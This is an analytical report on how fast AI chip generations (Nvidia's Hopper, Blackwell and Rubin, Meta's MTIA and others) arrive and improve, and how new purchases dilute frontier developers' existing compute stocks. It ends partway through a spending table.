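# How the rapid replacement of AI chips affects the race to train frontier models

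## AI chips, chip generations and the companies that compete for them

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of the multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all AI chips, and the heads of most large AI companies say they would buy more than they can get. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, chips and computing time on them account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

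A chip generation is a new accelerator design that a company sells in volume. Nvidia's chips supplied about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The company has gone from Ampere to Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin since 2020, and a new design now arrives at least once a year. Frontier developers, which train the largest and most capable models, therefore always hold some outdated chips. How much this affects their competition depends first on what a newer chip does better.

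### How generations differ

The main measure of an AI chip is its speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A speed figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, and over the past decade developers have learned to work with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Nvidia lists a single Rubin chip at 4 petaFLOP/s (4,000 trillion operations a second) with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit and 35 with 4-bit. Manufacturers often advertise a higher figure that assumes sparsity, meaning that half the numbers in a table are zeros and the chip can skip them. The speed without sparsity is called the dense speed.

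An AI chip's performance depends on its memory as well as its processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor, holds the model while the chip works on it. Its size limits how large a model fits, and its speed limits how quickly the processor gets data. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so their performance also depends on the links between chips. A scale-up system is a group of chips linked so closely that they can hold and run one large model together. For the A100 and H100, the usual group was a server of eight. With Blackwell, it became a rack of 72, the NVL72, which Nvidia describes as "a single, massive GPU".

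| Chip (generation) | Year | 8-bit speed, dense (teraFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Link speed per chip (TB/s) | Chips in a scale-up system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 8 |
| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 8 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | late 2024 | 5,000 | 186 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 72 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 5,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 72 |
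| Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 | 288 | 19.2 | 3.0 | 72 |

The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so its speed is Nvidia's figure for 8-bit integers. The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 8 bits, but SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* explains that it improves on 4-bit arithmetic and memory. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that Rubin racks had shipped, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* puts Rubin sales at nearly $20 billion in the first quarter of production shipments.

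Newer chips also draw more power. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, compared with 400 for the A100, and the GB300 runs at 1,400. The important measure for a data centre is how much computing it gets from its available electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a figure of 1,453 watts for an installed H100, including its share of the server and network, and 2,090 for a GB200. At those figures, a megawatt can run about 690 H100s or about 480 GB200s, and that many GB200s have the same 8-bit speed as 1,200 H100s.

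Prices per chip have also risen, from $5,700 for the P100, Nvidia's flagship in 2016, to $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. But buyers look at price-performance, the peak computing speed per dollar, and the H100's was seventeen times the P100's.

### Training and inference

Developers use their chips for training and inference. To train a model, the chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. A frontier training run, one of the largest of its day, occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s in 2024, one of the largest known runs at that point. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests.

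The same chips can both train models and serve customers, and companies move them between the two uses. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic describes its computing power as one shared pool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of the $8.95 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026, at most 27% went to serving customers, and at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic also says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", meaning that more chips would have let it sell more.

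During inference, a model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for every token. An H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it needs to read one byte. A parameter stored in one byte needs only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a chip that served one user at a time would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. Operators avoid this by batching, which is processing hundreds of requests together so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them.

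However, each conversation in the batch also takes up memory for the text so far, and the older systems run out of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, more than the 640 gigabytes that eight H100s have in total. At 4 bits it would fit, leaving 140 gigabytes for conversations. A rack of 72 GB200s has 13.4 terabytes, so even the 8-bit version leaves more than 12 terabytes free.

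### H100-equivalents and what they miss

Companies own chips of different generations and from different makers, so comparing their total computing power requires a common unit. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s. By this measure, an A100 counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents, Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.7, a GB200 or GB300 as 2.5, and a Rubin as 8.8.

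H100-equivalents don't account for memory or links between chips, though customers pay for both. The H200, a later Hopper chip, counts as exactly one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, according to DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*. Surveys by SemiAnalysis from August 2025, which Epoch AI uses in its estimates, found hourly rents of $1.30 for an H100, $1.60 for an H200, $3.30 for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300. The H100 and the GB200 cost almost the same per unit of peak speed. The H200 rented for about a fifth more than the H100, and the GB300 for about a fifth more than the GB200, though neither is faster than its predecessor at 8-bit precision.

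The gap is much wider in agentic inference, where a model works through a long task with a great deal of text in memory. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li, compares all the AI chips sold up to mid-2026 with the total a year earlier. Peak 8-bit speed had grown 2.6 times, and estimated capacity for agentic inference 4.6 times. Li's index models how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has about 262,000 tokens already stored and adds about 1,000 new ones. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that a GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s by this measure, but to only two and a half by peak speed.

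For the step from GB300 to Rubin, H100-equivalents err in the other direction and overstate the gain. A Rubin has 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of a GB300 but only about 2.2 times its modelled inference capacity, probably because its memory is just 2.4 times as fast. Over the two steps combined, one Rubin replaces 17 or 18 H200s at this kind of work, about twice what the H100-equivalent count implies. The index does not account for how mature the software is, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. Even so, H100-equivalents probably overstate the inference capacity of a stock of Hopper chips relative to newer chips. They are a better guide to training, which depends more on raw arithmetic.

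### Owning and renting

The companies that train the best-known models often do not own the chips they use. Most of the world's accelerators belong to hyperscalers, the large general cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those three, Meta and Oracle made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales that quarter were $60.1 billion to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to a group of AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises.

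OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their AI chips. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. Google and Meta mostly own the chips they use, as does xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. Large rental contracts commonly run for five years, which limits a developer's flexibility. A developer that signed for Hopper chips in 2024 may well still be paying for them in 2029. The owner carries the risk of what the chips will be worth when the contract ends. Developers also rent from rivals. Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which xAI built for its own models, and part of Colossus 2.

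### The best-supplied developers at the end of 2025

Five developers probably had more computing power than any others on 31 December 2025. The estimates below, from Epoch AI, cover what each had available on that date for research, training and inference, whoever owned the chips. They are now almost a year old.

| Developer | Million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Mostly owned or rented |
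|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.6 | Owned by parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | Owned by parent company |
| xAI | 0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | Owned |

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. OpenAI published the power capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted it into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's fleet mirrors what Nvidia sold in each year. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave a similar figure, 1.6 million. xAI's figure is based largely on SpaceX's own statements about its two sites near Memphis. The main evidence for Anthropic's figure is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor, so the memo is not a neutral source. However, one Amazon campus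 in Indiana, built for Anthropic, accounted for about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above one million is plausible.

The amount of computing power available for frontier AI is uncertain at Google DeepMind and Meta. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, more than any other company, but about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves both outside customers and business users of Google's Gemini models. Meta needs perhaps half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Neither company discloses the share left for frontier AI, and Epoch AI calls parts of its method guesswork, so it is unclear whether DeepMind had more computing power than OpenAI.

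Buyers worldwide had by then acquired chips totaling about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers together probably used less than half of them.

The order of the five companies in the table may well be different today. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about $6.8 billion in all of 2025. Anthropic also now rents Colossus 1, which made up nearly half of xAI's total in the table.

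A relatively small number of new chips can match a large stock of old ones. At 8.8 H100-equivalents each, about 200,000 Rubins equal the peak speed of everything OpenAI had in operation at the end of 2025. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubins in a 100-megawatt site, so 200,000 would need about half a gigawatt, compared with 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI's fleet. Supply is also sufficient, at least for buyers who can secure a place in the queue. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about two million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire stock nine months earlier. A latecomer with enough money could in principle buy within months what a leader took years to assemble. But the leader can buy the same new chips, and its old ones still work, so it remains an open question whether a large existing stock is a lasting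 advantage.

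## How often new chips and new models arrive

How long a stock of chips stays competitive depends partly on how often better ones arrive in quantity. Nvidia and AMD, its main rival in GPUs, both promise a new AI chip every year. In March 2026, Meta announced that it could release one "every six months or less", compared with one to two years for the industry. But Meta makes these chips for its own use, mainly for inference, so its schedule is a poor guide to how fast the hardware for frontier training changes.

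### Meta's six-month schedule

Meta designs its Meta Training and Inference Accelerators (MTIA) with Broadcom. Each consists of chiplets, which are small pieces of silicon in one package. Some chiplets do the arithmetic, while others handle networking or the connection to the host computer. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) explains that engineers can upgrade one kind of chiplet and keep the rest, which takes months rather than years. The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also share a chassis, rack and network, so a new chip fits into the same space as the old one.

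Meta keeps up its pace of one release every six months by developing chips in parallel. The company says that chips often reach production two years after designers make their assumptions about what models will need. In September 2026, it was testing the MTIA 450 while finishing the design of the MTIA 500, according to Mint's *Bid to cut Nvidia dependence*.

The specifications below come from Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*.

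| Chip | Main use | 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | 1,200 | 216 | 6.1 | In production by March 2026 |
| MTIA 400 | General | 6,000 | 288 | 9.2 | Production probably from September 2026 |
| MTIA 450 | Inference | 7,000 | 288 | 18.4 | In data centres in the first half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Inference | 10,000 | 384–512 | 27.6 | In data centres in late 2027 |

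The date for the MTIA 400 is an inference. The Indian Express' *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (2026) carries a Reuters report on an internal memo, which says production of a chip code-named Iris will start in September. Testing had taken only six weeks and found no major problems. Iris is one of the four MTIA chips, and it is probably the 400, because the 300 was already in production and the 450 and 500 have other code names. If Meta keeps to these dates, its four chips will arrive about seven months apart on average. That is close to the claim, though most of the scheduled dates are still in the future.

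From the MTIA 400 to the 450, memory speed doubles but 8-bit arithmetic gets only a sixth faster, which reflects the focus on inference. The MTIA 500 is due at the end of 2027, more than a year after the first shipments of Nvidia's Rubin. It will have much faster memory than Rubin but less than 60% of its 8-bit speed. Meta had also planned a chip for both training and inference, Olympus, for 2028 or 2029. Yee Jiun Song, who runs the chip programme, said in an interview reported in Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid”* that Meta cancelled the project partly because of cost. Song said that a 30% higher price for a chip that does both jobs becomes unacceptable when a company is installing gigawatts of capacity.

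So Meta still buys large numbers of GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and depends on their schedules.

### Volume launches from 2024 to 2026

The table below shows when the four largest American suppliers began shipping each chip in volume or made it generally available to cloud customers. The dates come from the suppliers' announcements and are accurate to within a month or two.

| Period | Nvidia | AMD | Google | Amazon |
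|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | H200 | | | |
| Late 2024 | GB200 | MI325X | TPU v6e (Trillium) | Trainium2 |
| Mid-2025 | GB300 | MI355X | | |
| Late 2025 | | | TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Trainium3 |
| August 2026 | Rubin | | | |

Nvidia launched four chips in about 26 months, or one every eight or nine months. However, the H200 and GB300 were only upgrades of existing designs. Nvidia took about 20 months to move from the Blackwell architecture to the next one, Rubin.

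Google and Amazon each released their latest chip about a year after the one before it. Amazon had previously taken more than two years to go from the first Trainium to the second. AMD scheduled its next chip, the MI455X, for the second half of 2026 and was already publishing performance figures for it in July. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, has also announced yearly releases.

The four suppliers together made ten launches in 26 months, an average of about one every three months, but the launches came in clusters six to eight months apart. In this sense the six-month cycle is real for the market as a whole, but none of these suppliers follows it individually. A developer benefits from it only if its software runs on several kinds of chip. Anthropic is well placed because it uses Trainiums, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. A developer that depends on Nvidia alone has to wait longer for a large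 improvement.

### From announcement to use

A chip generation can be dated from its announcement, its first shipment to a paying customer, its volume ramp (when deliveries grow from a few systems to thousands), or the day customers can run work on the chip. Suppliers tend to advertise the earliest of these dates, but only the last two change how much computing power a developer has.

For Rubin, these dates were months apart. R&D World (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the Vera Rubin platform was in "full production". (Vera is the ordinary processor that accompanies the Rubin chips in a rack.) But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that Nvidia only began to increase component production that spring and shipped the first racks to paying customers in August. Microsoft was apparently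 the first to deploy them. By November, racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

| Stage | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed announcement | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| First volume shipments | Around December 2024 | August 2026 |
| Sales in the first large quarter | $11 billion | Nearly $20 billion |
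| Use by cloud customers | From February 2025 | Between August and November 2026 |

In August 2024, Fortune (2024) relayed a report by The Information that design flaws would delay Blackwell chips by three months or more, with large shipments not expected until early 2025. SemiAnalysis traced the main problem to the chip's design, but the rack also caused trouble. It drew about 125 kilowatts, while most data centres were built for 12 to 20 kilowatts per rack. Suppliers also had to deal with overheating, leaking water connections and complicated circuit boards.

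Rubin avoided most of this because it reuses the Blackwell rack design, called Oberon. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, also point to a simpler tray without internal cables and Nvidia's experience fixing the copper connections between Blackwell chips. The software transition was also easier. Engineers had to rewrite Hopper's kernels, small programs that carry out a particular operation efficiently on a particular chip, because they do not run on Blackwell. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, so engineers can optimize them for the new chip later.

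The large clouds put Rubin into service in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell needed, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Nvidia calls this the fastest ramp in its history, which is true in dollars. But Blackwell displaced the older chip in Nvidia's sales more quickly, despite its problems. Rubin's $20 billion was less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, while Blackwell's $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 was nearly a third.

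The number of Rubin chips in those sales is uncertain. Before the quarter ended, Tom's Hardware estimated that the sales would amount to 2,550 to 3,975 racks, containing about 183,500 to 286,100 Rubins. It assumed that each rack costs $5 million to $7.8 million and that Nvidia sells only complete racks. Even 183,500 Rubins would nearly match the peak speed of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

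Buyers also need time and staff to adopt each new generation. The Meta memo describes adopting the latest GPUs as "a heavy lift" that has slowed the company down. Later transitions may not be as easy as the one to Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues expect Feynman, the generation due in 2028, to require many new kernels because its architecture is completely different.

### The reported delay of the Kyber rack

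Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027, between Rubin and Feynman. Its new rack for this chip, Kyber, would join 144 chip packages, rather than 72, into one scale-up system. On 5 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would not ship until 2028, a delay of more than a year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributes the delay to the circuit board that carries every connection between the chips in the rack. The board has 78 layers, measures nearly a square metre and replaces more than 20,000 cables. Copper connections lose signal quality as the number of layers grows, which makes such a board very hard to manufacture.

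Nvidia considered bolting two of the older racks back to back as a stopgap. According to SemiAnalysis, it dropped the idea because its largest customers did not want to run two linked racks as one machine. Nvidia had also replaced the planned four-chiplet version of Rubin Ultra with a two-chiplet version, which halves the computing power of each package.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," but did not say whether it meant the original schedule or a revised one. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported that Nvidia denied the delay and that Taiwanese suppliers expected little effect on the chips themselves. Ten days after the original report, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November, Nvidia again said its roadmap was on track.

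These accounts are compatible if Rubin Ultra arrives in 2027 in the older rack. Nvidia would then keep its yearly schedule, but the 2027 system would be much smaller than planned. A rack with 72 two-chiplet packages has 144 computing chiplets, a quarter of the 576 in a Kyber rack with the original chip. Nvidia's largest scale-up system would stay at 72 packages for another year, so buyers of Blackwell and Rubin racks would fall less far behind than the roadmap suggested.

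### Advertised and measured gains

A release schedule is also of little use without the size of each improvement. At the January announcement, Nvidia advertised Rubin as 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell for training and five times as fast for inference, with a tenfold reduction in the cost of generating a token.

The training figure is a ratio of peak 4-bit speeds, 35 petaFLOP/s against 10, not the result of a timed training run. The speed of a real run also depends on other factors, including whether developers can train at such low precision. The inference figure is based on 50 petaFLOP/s, which is more than the chip's dense speed, probably because of a feature that discards half of certain intermediate values during a calculation. Ibarra and colleagues note that Nvidia has published no data on how this affects the accuracy of a model's answers. In January Nvidia also gave a memory speed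 of 22 terabytes per second, about 15% more than the 19.2 in its later specifications.

In July 2026, CoreWeave published inference test results for a pre-production Rubin rack, measured as output per megawatt. The rack ran DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on requests of about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Ibarra and colleagues compared these results with their own tests of Blackwell racks and added estimates of what each system costs to own and run. They did not verify CoreWeave's data.

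They summarize Rubin's result as 5.4 times the performance per megawatt and five times the performance per dollar of a GB200. In their detailed figures, however, both numbers compare Rubin with the GB300, at 300 tokens per second per user. No GB200 configuration reached that speed. At lower speeds, Rubin's lead was much smaller.

| Tokens per second for each user | Output per megawatt, against GB300 in July 2026 | Output per dollar, against Blackwell in July 2026 | Output per megawatt, against GB200 with 2025 software |
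|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | About 2 times | About 1.5 times (GB200) | Under 3 times at the lowest speeds |
| 150 | Between 2 and 4 times | Between 1.5 and 3 times (GB200) | About 10 times |
| 200 | About 4 times | About 3 times (GB200) | About 6 times |
| 300 | 5.4 times | 5 times (GB300) | GB200 cannot reach this speed |

Rubin's lead over Blackwell grows with speed because of batching. To give each user faster answers, an operator has to process fewer requests together, and Blackwell's total output then falls steeply. At 300 tokens per second, a GB300 rack is at the end of its range and produces so little that almost any working system compares well with it. Ibarra and colleagues describe 150 tokens per second as about 50% faster than the premium "fast mode" of today's frontier models, which puts that mode at about 100. Most current traffic is therefore probably at 100 or below, where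 Rubin offers twice Blackwell's output per megawatt and 1.5 times its output per dollar. This is consistent with Li's estimate that a Rubin has 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300.

The gain per dollar is smaller than the gain in speed because Rubin costs more to own. Ibarra and colleagues put the cost at $3.57 per chip-hour, compared with $1.84 for a GB200 and $2.36 for a GB300. Even if Rubin delivered its full 3.5-fold speed advantage in training, a dollar would buy only about 1.8 times as much training as on a GB200.

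The tenfold gain in the last column, which Nvidia highlighted, compares Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. Better software alone has made Blackwell considerably faster since then, so part of the gain comes from software rather than the new chip. Rubin should get faster too as its software, which is still new, improves. The test may also understate Rubin's advantage, because Rubin's extra memory matters most for larger models and long conversations, and CoreWeave tested neither. A twofold gain is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for ordinary inference, and it will probably rise. Neither CoreWeave nor SemiAnalysis tested training.

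### How often new models arrive

New frontier models arrive more often than new chips. The table lists the main releases of three leading developers over about a year, leaving out smaller and specialised models.

| Developer | Main releases, February 2025 to March 2026 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December), GPT-5.4 (March) | 2.4 months |
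| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Opus 4.5 (November), Opus 4.6 (February) | 2.3 months |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 5.4 months |

The pace did not slow in the following months. By July 2026, Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5. Chinese developers also released new models quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, and by July SemiAnalysis was preparing to test its successor, Kimi K3.

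New models arrive more often than new chips mainly because a new model does not need a new factory process, circuit board or rack. Developers can train an existing model further on the chips they already have, for example by rewarding it for solving programming problems, and release the result a few months later. A chip supplier with a better idea has to take it through design, testing, manufacturing and installation, and a mistake such as Blackwell's delays it by months.

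As a result, developers produce several models on one generation of hardware. About 20 months passed between the first volume shipments of Blackwell and those of Rubin. A developer that releases a model every 2.4 months would release eight in that time. Not all eight would require a frontier training run, since many releases are improved versions of an earlier model. Developers rarely disclose which models they trained from scratch, but the interval between completely new models is certainly longer than the table suggests, and may be closer to the interval between chip architectures.

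The difference in pace also makes it hard to design chips for particular models. Designers have to guess what models will look like two years later, so Meta prefers small, frequent changes to its chips. The difference also means hardware often outlasts the models that first ran on it. DeepSeek R1 appeared in January 2025, just as the first GB200 racks were reaching customers. When CoreWeave used R1 to test Rubin 18 months later, Ibarra and colleagues objected that few people still used the model, but they treated the GB200 as a relevant choice for anyone buying computing capacity that month.

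## How new purchases dilute an existing stock of chips

Chips that a company already owns keep their speed when better ones go on sale. A thousand H100s can do as many operations per second in 2026 as they could in 2023, but they make up a smaller share of the world's computing power because the total keeps growing. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a company that bought none that year lost about two-thirds of its share.

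### How quickly a fixed stock loses share

If a company holds a fixed stock of chips C while the world's stock W multiplies by g every year, the company's share after t years is C/(W × gᵗ), or its original share divided by gᵗ. The share halves when gᵗ = 2, which takes ln 2 / ln g years. If the world's stock triples every year (g = 3), the share halves in 0.693/1.099 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

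The table applies the same formula to other growth rates, taken from *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* and from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time for a fixed stock to halve relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, 2025 | 3.0 times | 7.6 months |
| World stock, year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 8.7 months |
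| Computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9.1 months |
| World capacity for agentic inference, year to mid-2026 | 4.6 times | 5.5 months |
| Computation in frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

The 2.5-fold rate is for new sales, not the whole stock, but a stock eventually grows at the same rate as the purchases added to it. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the first Rubin shipments. For now, a fixed stock probably takes about nine months to lose half its share of the total, and Rubin could shorten that time.

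A fixed stock falls behind frontier training runs even faster. A stock that could complete one of the largest runs of a given year in three months would need about 15 months for a frontier run of the size typical a year later.

To keep its share of the world's AI chips, a company has to increase its stock as fast as the world total grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from around 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. This outpaced the world total, so OpenAI's share grew.

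### The turnover of Nvidia's stock

Epoch AI has estimated the combined speed of Nvidia's AI chips, by generation, for each quarter up to the end of 2024. In early 2023, Ampere chips supplied 86% of the total and Hopper chips 3%. By the end of 2024, Hopper supplied 77% and Ampere 21%.

The Ampere chips' combined speed barely fell in that time, from 840 to 820 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is a million trillion operations a second), while Nvidia's total rose from just under 1,000 to about 3,900. Volta, the generation before Ampere, had likewise fallen from a 95% share in the third quarter of 2020 to 33% at the end of 2021, even though its combined speed rose slightly.

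A newer dataset from Epoch AI includes Blackwell and lists estimated sales since 2022 in H100-equivalents. The last two rows of this table are totals for the Nvidia chips in that dataset.

| Date | Ampere | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 86% | 3% | – |
| End of 2023 | 62% | 33% | – |
| End of 2024 | 21% | 77% | – |
| End of 2024 (sales since 2022) | 7% | 82% | 11% |
| September 2025 (sales since 2022) | 3% | 43% | 54% |

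The two datasets give different figures for Ampere at the end of 2024, partly because the newer one leaves out chips Nvidia sold in 2020 and 2021. But the newer figures show the same pattern for Hopper. Nvidia was still selling Hopper chips in 2025, so their total computing power grew by about a fifth in nine months, but their share still nearly halved.

Up to 2024, a chip generation and its predecessors typically fell below half of the total computing power of Nvidia chips about four years after that generation was introduced. Hopper and Ampere together fell below half about three years after the first H100 shipments. Sales also shifted quickly within the Blackwell generation. By January 2026, the B300, the chip in GB300 systems, made up most of the computing power Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

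*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that by mid-2026, Blackwell made up about half of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold to date. Its share of the world's estimated capacity for agentic inference was higher, at 73%. If Nvidia still supplied about two-thirds of the world's total peak computing power, Blackwell made up about three-quarters of Nvidia's part.

### How much more computing power a dollar buys

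Part of this growth comes from better chips and part from more spending. Knowing how much computing power buyers get for their money helps separate the two.

Epoch AI has calculated the performance per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It multiplied the number of each chip sold by the chip's peak performance, added up the results for 24 chip models, and divided the total by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. It measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip doesn't score higher just for processing numbers half as long twice as fast.

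The average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a rate that doubles performance per dollar every 1.7 years. But the improvement was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled every year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2024 delivered on average 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

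| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of spending, second quarter of 2024 | Share of spending, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (for the Chinese market) | 0.3 | 10% | 0% |
| H100 and H200 | 0.8 in early 2023, 1.0 in late 2025 | 70% | 1% |
| GB200 | 1.8 | 0% | 26% |
| GB300 | 2.3 | 0% | 53% |
| Trainium2 | 4.4 | Under 1% | 2% |
| TPU v6e | 5.9 | 0% | 3% |
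| Other | 1.6 in mid-2024, 2.4 in late 2025 | 19% | 15% |

Most of the improvement in value for money came from the switch to a new generation of chips, and little came from falling prices for existing ones. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, that made the chip about 25% better value over nearly three years.

The size of the 2025 jump also depends on which arithmetic is measured. The GB300's score apparently includes its faster 4-bit arithmetic, but at 8 bits it is no faster than the GB200 and costs about 16% more. If only 8-bit speed is counted, the chips bought in 2025 were perhaps 70% better value than those bought in 2024, rather than 91%.

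The longer-term trend is slower. Performance per dollar across chip designs has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year, according to Epoch AI. The 49% rate may be too high for a long-run forecast because it is based on only three years, which include one very successful generation.

### A simple model of a company's stock

A company's stock can be modelled as the sum, over all past years, of what it spent on chips multiplied by the computing power that a dollar bought that year:

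stock = (spending × price-performance in year 1) + (spending × price-performance in year 2) + … + (spending × price-performance in the latest year)

Suppose spending grows by a factor s each year and price-performance by a factor q. Each year's purchases then add sq times as much computing power as the previous year's. If the latest year's purchases add one unit, the previous year's added 1/(sq), the year before that added 1/(sq)², and so on. Over a long history, these amounts sum to sq/(sq − 1). The latest year's share of the stock is one divided by that sum, or 1 − 1/(sq).

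Epoch AI notes that the largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, so s = 1.7 is a reasonable value. With q = 1.49, sq is 2.53, and the latest year's purchases make up about 60% of the stock. Purchases from the previous year make up 24%, those from the year before that 9%, and everything older 6%.

With these values, the model implies that new purchases of computing power grow by a factor of 2.53 a year, close to the measured rate of 2.5 since 2024. The world's stock grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, so 62% of it was less than a year old.

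Epoch AI's spending and price-performance data for 2023 to 2025 give a higher figure for the end of 2025.

| Year | Spending on AI chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of computing power bought in the three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | 0.88 | 6% |
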